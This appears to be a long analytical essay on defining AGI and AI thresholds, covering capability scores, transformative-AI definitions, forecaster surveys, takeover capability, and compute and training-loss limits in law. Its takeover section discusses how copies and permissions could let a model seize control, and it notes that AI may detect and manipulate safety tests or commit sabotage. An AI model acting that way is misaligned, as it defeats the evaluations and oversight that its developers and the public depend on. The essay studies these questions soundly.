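Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes two thresholds for AGI. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes Legg's test, which requires a system to pass a broad set of typical human tasks and then requires teams with full access to its workings to search for months without finding a weak point. Unusually for a definition of AGI, the test specifies what evidence is needed, though someone still has to decide how small a flaw counts as a weak point.

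Legg has also described AGI as performing better than a typical human on "virtually all" the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that this lowered the standard he and Legg had discussed publicly a year earlier. The launch essay of the DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps direct, sets a higher standard, requiring all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). No person has world-class abilities in everything. A post on the forum LessWrong, *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, objects that such standards present AGI as a human-level milestone that almost no human reaches.

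| Definition | What it measures | Compared with | How it treats uneven ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work, done autonomously | Humans, without saying which | Allows failures outside "most" work |
| Morris and colleagues | Breadth and level of performance | Percentiles of skilled adults | Allows failures outside "most" tasks |
| Chollet | Efficiency of learning new skills | Human learners | Considers only one ability |
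| Legg's minimal AGI | Typical cognitive tasks | Most people | Allows no weak point that testers can find |

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace such phrases with a number. It defines AGI as AI that can match the range and quality of a well-educated adult's thinking, and it scores a system in four steps.

1. They take ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.
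2. They give each ability 10 points and divide these among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules.
3. They test each skill with tasks like those in human ability tests and award full, partial or no marks.
4. They add up the points. A total of 100 percent means AGI.

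GPT-5 got full marks in reasoning for deduction, understanding beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, which makes 7 out of 10. The full results were:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
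| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could retain what it had learned from one session to the next, such as the name of someone the user had introduced the day before. Users can get around this by pasting in long records of earlier work, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider the resulting generality an illusion because the workaround fails on tasks that take weeks.

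The total looks more exact than the marks it adds up. The method describes tasks without fixing a set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available and developers have less chance to train for them. But two assessors may give the same model different marks as a result, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the much stronger models released since GPT-5 have no official score. Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, gave a 50 percent chance in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 95 percent matters because all five missing points could come from one ability, so a model could pass with only half marks for long-term memory storage.

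### What happens when the weights change

Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. Doubling the weights of the three memory abilities lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 50 percent. Doubling the weights of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises it from 57 to 66 percent. GPT-5 stays ahead of GPT-4 either way because it did at least as well on all ten abilities.

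In most pairs of rival systems, neither is better on every dimension. For example, system A might know a great deal but barely learn, while system B is mediocre at everything.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 65 |
| Reasoning | 85 | 65 |
| Learning | 30 | 65 |
| Average with equal weights | 70 | 65 |
| Average if learning counts for half | 60 | 65 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 65 |

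A is closer to AGI if the three abilities have equal weight, but B is closer if learning counts for half of the total and the other two abilities for a quarter each. A and B tie when learning counts for about 42 percent, and no fact about either system shows whether the right weight is above or below that. If both sets of weights are acceptable, "A is closer to AGI than B" is neither true nor false on Fine's theory. "GPT-5 is closer than GPT-4" is true on every acceptable set of weights, at least if the ten marks are right and no acceptable set puts all its weight on abilities where the two tie.

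An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but a "no weak area" rule does not. If the rule requires at least 60 in every ability, B passes and A fails, and A would still fail if its knowledge score rose to 100. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a strict version that takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities and requires every family to pass its own cut-off. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed an intermediate test with ten very different tasks. They would treat success at any eight as strong evidence of generality, so a system could fail two completely.

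The choice between these rules can greatly change real scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies several of them to an earlier version of the scores published by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which GPT-5 had 58 percent. Its formula raises each ability score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest matters. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and GPT-5 drops to 16 percent.

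Even that 16 percent depends on how the calculation handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a million times smaller would have reduced the result to about 4 percent. Fourati's preferred measure averages over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24 percent, but that range is as open to dispute as equal weights.

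How much progress a forecaster sees also depends on which rule they use. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 percent and nothing else changed, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while its true geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

All these rules give the same result for a system with full marks in everything, so a policy could avoid the dispute over weights by requiring 100 percent. But a system could be dangerous long before it reached that score, which Hendrycks and colleagues explain represents mastery of every tested ability, more than a college degree implies. Requiring full marks also leaves open which abilities to test. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, whereas *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score in which sensing and movement count for half. A system with perfect cognitive abilities but no body would score 100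 percent on the first scale and 50 percent on the second.

### Whether the term is worth keeping

Toner thinks people should stop using the term "AGI". She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which was harmless while every real system was far from all of them. People could use the term to mean something much more capable than a spam filter, and others understood. But AI's abilities are now uneven, with some far above human level and others far below, so the best systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. If AI had improved evenly, systems might have met the various definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that by early 2026 some serious people had declared AGI achieved, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

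*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) objects to the term as a goal for the field. The definitions it collects show how little agreement there is about that goal. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence, and another requires an AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Two laboratories could both say they are pursuing AGI and mean projects of very different difficulty.

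In June 2026 Irving replied to this sort of criticism by arguing that a destination can be clear from afar and vague close up. A driver leaving Edinburgh for London knows which way to go, even though nobody can say at which house London begins. Toner would accept most of this, since her cloud is also easy to point at from a distance. They differ over whether the term "AGI" is still useful now that systems are close.

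The analogy makes testable predictions about disagreement. People should agree that the car has not reached London while it is far away, disagree when it is in the suburbs, and agree that it has arrived when it is in the centre. Throughout, they should agree about which of two cars is closer to London.

The first part fits what has happened. Nobody mistook spam filters for AGI, and disagreement grew as systems improved. When some technology executives announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Legg called the claim premature. But the prediction about the two cars fits less well, because people who deny that AGI has arrived give different reasons. Bach wants systems that learn from far less data, and Ben Goertzel, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark. Better long-term memory would bring a model closer to the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues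 without necessarily satisfying Bach or Goertzel.

The different definitions of AGI seem to describe several distinct goals rather than one goal with a vague boundary. People pursuing these goals can work in the same direction for a long time and discover only near the end that they were aiming for different things. Irving's reply is a good answer to the complaint that AGI has no sharp boundary, but removing the ambiguity between definitions requires choosing one of them.

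The analogy's last prediction, that agreement will return, is untested. It seems plausible for a system that equals or beats people on every dimension anyone cares about, since such a system would be AGI whatever the weights. How long the disagreement lasts before then depends on how unevenly abilities improve. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already present, so the disagreement has lasted at least three years.

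Huxiu's commentary goes further, concluding from the dispute that AGI has not arrived, because the disagreement would have disappeared if AI had crossed the line. On Irving's view, disagreement shows only that a system is not yet a clear case of AGI. The system could be borderline, or already meet one definition but not another. If epistemicists are right that vague words have hidden boundaries, it could even have crossed the line without anyone being able to tell.

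A driver rarely needs to know exactly when they entered London, but a contract or safety commitment that takes effect at AGI needs a date. For these purposes, Toner recommends naming a more specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a human, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. These milestones have borderline cases too. "Fully automated" raises the question Anthropic faced with Claude Opus 4.6 about what supervision is allowed. But people who disagree about whether AI research is fully automated are at least arguing about the same activity, and they don't first have to agree on how much weight it gets relative to memory or vision.

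## Transformative AI and takeover capability: thresholds defined by what would happen to the world

A threshold can avoid the dispute over how to weigh memory against reasoning by leaving cognitive abilities out of its definition. "Transformative AI" refers only to the size of AI's effect on the world, and "takeover capability" means that an AI system, or a group of them, could take control from humanity if it tried. A system might therefore meet either definition despite large gaps in its abilities. Even a system without gaps would not be transformative if its owners never ran it.

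Because these definitions depend on the world as well as on the system, people can usually date a transformation only after it has happened, and nobody can safely test whether a takeover attempt would succeed.

### How large a change counts as transformative

The best-known definition comes from Holden Karnofsky, who wrote it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first describes transformative AI roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed version counts any AI that meets one of three conditions:

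- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that later becomes "widely credited" as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is a technology based on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

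The condition about jobs is the most exact. It fixes the list of jobs at 2016, so the target does not move as machines take over work. OpenAI's definition of AGI has that problem. But the condition concerns what AI could do, so a system could meet it before changing anything. The condition about scientists depends on what people later agree caused the transition. Karnofsky calls the detailed version "far from precise" and notes that neither version strictly implies the other.

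Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood how large a change it meant, partly because of talk about a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. By the six measures of human power and well-being that Open Philanthropy charted, the change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the world wars.

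Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to clear up the confusion by distinguishing three levels of transformative AI. All three require the potential for "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo.

| Level | Extent of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
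| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one domain, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to shift measures of human progress radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to "radically transformative" AI in this table, so two people can use the same term and mean changes of very different sizes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked a panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a scale with electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. They therefore gave a 70 percent chance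 of an impact at least as large as electricity's, but only a 35 percent chance of one at least as large as agriculture's. So the experts expect transformative AI by 2040 in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense but doubt it in Karnofsky's.

Choosing a level removes this ambiguity but leaves borderline cases, since "most important aspects of life" has no sharp boundary. Irreversibility alone doesn't narrow things down much, because, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out, the QWERTY keyboard is locked in too.

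### Thresholds based on growth and automation

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, put a number on the historical comparison. World output grew about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 and about 1 percent a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another tenfold acceleration, from today's 2 to 3 percent, would mean growth of 20 to 30 percent a year, enough to double the world economy in under four years.

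Cotra counts AI as transformative if using it wherever profitable would cause this growth. Cautious companies and slow regulators can therefore delay the effects of transformative AI, but not its arrival. However, nobody can determine the arrival date from economic statistics, because the growth in the definition might never happen.

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) instead uses actual output, defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Statisticians could determine whether this had happened, but only afterwards. If output doubled between 2031 and 2035, nobody in 2031 could confirm that the doubling had begun.

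Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020) that people could lose the chance to influence how AI development turns out before economic growth speeds up. If that is right, a government that waits for growth to cross a threshold could act too late, even if the threshold is precise enough to settle a bet.

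Another approach is to count tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median answers gave a 50 percent chance of reaching 90 percent of tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50 years. Respondents had to estimate even the share of tasks that AI could already automate (their median answer was 21.5 percent), so these cut-offs are less exact than they look.

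### When the Industrial Revolution began

Economic historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution, the event at the centre of these definitions, began. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates English productivity from 1250 to 1870 and finds no growth before 1600. Productivity then grew by 2 percent per decade until 1800 and by 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Other historians have found that output per person was already growing from 1270.

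| Possible starting point | Date |
|---|---|
| Output per person in England is growing | 1270 |
| Productivity in England starts to grow | 1600 |
| Industry begins changing from water power to coal on a large scale | 1770 |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Between 1760 and 1810, depending on the estimate |
| The eventual effects become more or less inevitable | Perhaps 1810 |

The speed-up in growth has a range of dates because the estimate changed between versions of the same paper. Bouscasse and colleagues dated it to 1760 in slides from 2022. A draft from March 2023 gave a similar date, with growth of 3 percent per decade up to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The latest estimate is around 1810.

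Part of the disagreement comes from ignorance, which better records might settle. Another part comes from ambiguity between output and productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land in production, so the break looks sharper in output than in productivity. There is also vagueness, because even with perfect figures for both, historians could still disagree about how fast growth has to be to count as a revolution.

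People living through the change had little chance of noticing it in the figures. On the latest estimate, productivity had been growing at the faster rate for a decade by 1820, but was still less than 3 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate.

The last row of the table comes from an Open Philanthropy footnote that separates the time when an effect becomes "locked in" from the time when most of it arrives. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still give dates decades apart if one means the lock-in and the other means the effect. Lock-in is also harder to observe, since it depends on whether anyone could still have prevented the outcome.

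It is also hard to attribute such a change to a single technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no consensus that any one technology, even the steam engine, has caused a change this large alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have caused such changes. It may therefore be unclear whether a forecast about "the first transformative AI system" was right, even after the world has plainly changed.

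An AI transition could be much faster than the Industrial Revolution. If economic growth jumped to 25 percent a year, people would probably disagree about the transition's date by a few years rather than a few centuries. That would be precise enough for most forecasts, but a safety policy would need to apply earlier.

### Two wordings with dates 69 years apart

Defining a milestone by what machines could do, instead of what they have done, means we don't have to wait for historians to judge whether it has been reached. But people may read such a definition in different ways. The clearest evidence of this comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15 percent of those contacted.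 The forecasts are now three years old, and they matter here because of the gap between them.

The survey defined human-level AI in two ways and gave each definition to a random subset of respondents. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and required only that automation be feasible, not that anyone adopt it.

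Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and gave the number of years until the event reached each probability. The others received numbers of years and gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so the headline dates are not a typical respondent's answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers, which show the same gap.

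| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, averaged forecast | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, averaged forecast | 2047 | 2116 |
| Median answer: years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Median answer: chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| 50% chance in the 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance in the 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Full automation should then arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it 69 years later. Similar gaps appeared in 2016 and 2022.

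Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. One other difference is that only the questions about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that, before the question about full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have thought about adoption despite the instructions.

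None of these explanations has much to do with borderline cases. "Every task" and "every occupation" are strict standards, and respondents were not arguing about whether 99 percent was close enough. The researchers had tested their questions on people who explained their interpretations aloud, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. People can still imagine different things when they read a strict, carefully worded milestone.

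The form of the question also affected the answers. People who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50 percent point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski proposes combining all the answers into a single estimate, which puts the 50 percent point at 2073. This averages two readings of the milestone without showing which one people should plan for. Adamczewski also finds that other publications have reported the earlier date, 2047, far more widely.

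AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists sensitivity to wording as a weakness of expert surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote a much more detailed definition for its 2026 survey. To meet it, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Excluding physical work removes one suspected cause of the earlier gap. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that it has been.

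The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The vote guarantees an answer, but it turns the question into a forecast of what the panel will think. Panelists could also still disagree about which tasks are useful. A footnote in the same publication gives another definition, based on top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks.

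### What "could take over if it tried" depends on

Discussions of takeover often start from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom says someone has a decisive strategic advantage if their technology and other advantages are enough to achieve complete world domination, whether or not they use them to do so. He suggests that the United States may have had such an advantage, or been in a position to get one, while it was the only nuclear power between 1945 and 1949.

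In that example, the advantage disappeared in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, although American bombs had not gotten worse. Jennifer McKitrick's *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) discusses a simpler case from philosophy, in which a key loses its power to open a certain door when someone changes the lock, although the key itself stays the same.

Whether a model can take over depends on its circumstances as well as on the model itself. Suppose a company runs a single copy of a model on an isolated computer, and people read everything it writes. The model may be unable to take over, however clever it is. The company then runs 100,000 copies, which write its software, manage its computers and help train the next model. The weights are identical, but the copies might now be able to seize control of the company and perhaps much more. If other companies and governments later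 use equally capable models to guard their own systems, the copies may again be unable to take over.

The number of copies of a model in use can change greatly without new training. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) estimates that the computing power needed to create the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. A test of one copy before release therefore measures only part of what determines whether a model crosses the threshold. The model could cross it months later because its owner bought more chips or gave it new permissions.

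The words "if it tried" leave other questions open. A thief who doesn't know a safe's combination can open it in the sense that some sequence of turns would work, but the owner cares how likely the thief is to find that sequence. A threshold for takeover likewise needs a probability of success and a time limit. It also needs a definition of control, which could range from controlling one company's computers to controlling every government. Supplying these details removes ambiguity, and a drafter could add an exact cut-off, such as a 1 percent chance of success within a year.

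Nobody could measure that chance directly, because a test in which the model succeeded would be the catastrophe itself. A simulation avoids the danger, but its results depend on the designers' guesses about how real institutions would respond. Anthropic also warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, in which case a model's failure on a test might not show that it lacks the capability.

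Evidence against takeover capability is easier to find than evidence for it. If every plausible route requires a model to work undetected for weeks, and the model loses track of its goal within an hour, evaluators can rule out a takeover without simulating one. This reasoning works best for weak models, because stronger models lack fewer of the necessary abilities. The threshold is therefore hardest to judge when models are close to it.

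### Substitutes for takeover capability

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a threshold called "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which concerns an earlier danger rather than takeover itself. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals on their own and for subterfuge. The threshold applies if they could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

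This wording makes the threshold depend partly on where a model is used, and the policy's table labels the column "Capability or usage threshold". The same model could meet the description inside an AI company, where it might influence how developers train its successors and judge their safety, but not when working in a customer's spreadsheet. Evaluators also don't have to decide whether a takeover would succeed, because sabotage that makes catastrophe more likely is enough to meet the threshold.

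Most of the vagueness of degree remains. "Highly relied on", "extensive", "moderate" and "substantially" all have borderline cases, and the policy gives no number for any of them. "Plausible" is vague too, but it also sets a standard of evidence, so the threshold can apply before anyone has proved the danger. Anthropic accepts that developers' first safety arguments may be fairly simple and rest mainly on what their models cannot do, provided developers start making these arguments while the risk is only plausible.

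One part of the threshold, an increase in the odds of a catastrophe, would be hard to check even in hindsight. Historians can see that the Industrial Revolution happened. But if an AI system's sabotage raised the odds of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 3 percent and the catastrophe never came, the historical record might look the same as it would have without the sabotage.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into four stages. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the coding work of the best human engineer in AI research, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all of AI research, and then a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better than any human at that work. The last stage is a system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

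A threshold that names a job and a human standard depends much less on outside defences. A company could give a model real coding work and compare the results with those of its best engineers, without having to predict how an army would respond to an attack. The definition also accounts for copies by requiring the model to be cheap enough to run in large numbers. But "many copies" and "far better" remain vague, and the final stage, which covers every cognitive task, raises the same difficulties as defining AGI.

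None of these stages is a threshold for takeover. In the scenario's darker ending, AI is superintelligent by early 2028 but does not kill humanity until 2030, after governments have let it build a huge robot economy. Two people could agree that a model is a superhuman coder but disagree about how close it is to being able to take over, because only one of them expects governments to keep such systems away from factories and weapons.

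## Replacing the concept with something countable: compute, training loss and spending

Before training a model, a developer can calculate the number of arithmetic operations it will take, known as training compute, without forecasting the model's effects or settling what intelligence is. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have therefore written training compute thresholds into their AI laws, and these are the most exact thresholds in force. Others have proposed limits based on the cost of training or, since November 2026, on how well a model predicts text.

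### Counting operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total, C:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters (learned numbers) the model uses for each token, or word fragment, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The factor is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training software corrects the model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Another two trillion tokens would take the total past 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

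A developer whose model passes that line must notify the European Commission, but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other grounds. California's Senate Bill 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>, which first appeared in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

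Some of these laws also set thresholds in dollars. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million.

### What belongs in the total

The formula covers one training run, but developers now build models in many stages. The AI Act's preamble counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the generation of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for training another. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and other material modifications but does not mention synthetic data. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations to write five trillion tokens. A developer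 who generated that much text to train a small model would reach the AI Act's threshold before that training began, but could argue that the count under SB 53 was still zero.

Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, raises a similar question, because the small model gains abilities from the larger model's training. If all of that training counts toward the small model's total, nearly every imitator of a frontier model exceeds the threshold, but if none of it counts, a very capable imitator may be far below. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

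Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies another company's model, for example by fine-tuning it, generally takes on the legal duties of a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Four companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30 percent of that original compute, and together more than double the total without any of them crossing the threshold. The same drift occurs when a developer compares each model only with the previous one.

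Outsiders have a harder time measuring compute, because they usually have to estimate it from the hardware and rarely know how close to full speed the chips ran. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. If the chips average 40 percent of full speed, the run takes 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If they average 35 percent, it takes 0.91 × 10<sup>25</sup> and stays below the threshold.

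None of these arguments is about vagueness, since a longer definition would specify what to include and the company's own records would show how fast the chips ran. The more serious problem is that even an exact and complete compute total may reveal little about what a model can do.

### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. 机器之心 reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that many took far fewer. McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs. He thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding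 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and later stages of training.

This matters for SB 53, which requires developers to publish a report with each new model above the compute threshold. A developer could release a more capable model trained with less compute and not have to publish a report. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

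Lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only a tenfold gain in efficiency, and some gains are larger. The AI company Magic says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. The run cost about $500,000 and used about half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, or roughly a sixtieth of the European threshold. Magic then spent about $4 million on a larger run and estimates that an equally good model would otherwise have cost more than $100 million. The comparison covers only how well the models predict text, but it shows how quickly a threshold in dollars can go out of date.

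Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses while answering. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that greater ability comes from larger training runs, while companies have turned to methods such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. A model's training compute is the same whether it has a minute or a day to reason.

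### Pachocki's proposal to limit training loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −ln *p* over the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

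Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. A model that predicts text better can also compress it into less space, and Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in compression is the key to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models and recommended loss as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers can measure loss before the later stages of training, and it does not reach a maximum as scores on ordinary benchmarks do.

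The proposal is that developers commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. David Manheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls to about 0.68–0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732.

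Developers may not have long to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.761 to 0.70 in less than five months.

A limit of this kind would specify exactly when to stop but not when to resume. Pachocki wants a "concrete milestone" for resuming and suggests a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Somebody would still have to decide how reliable the successor must be, so the proposal moves the hardest judgement from the limit on models to the condition for lifting it.

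Companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If the word is a single token, the loss is 1.39. If the company's software splits the word into two tokens, and the model gives each a probability of one half, the average loss is 0.69 for the same prediction. Manheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so without an adjustment Anthropic's models would look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would correct for the difference, if every company used the same test text.

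### Equal losses and unequal models

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued against relying on loss as a limit. The main objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. The figures below, as reported by 机器之心, show each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Each company measured loss on its own data, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

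| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

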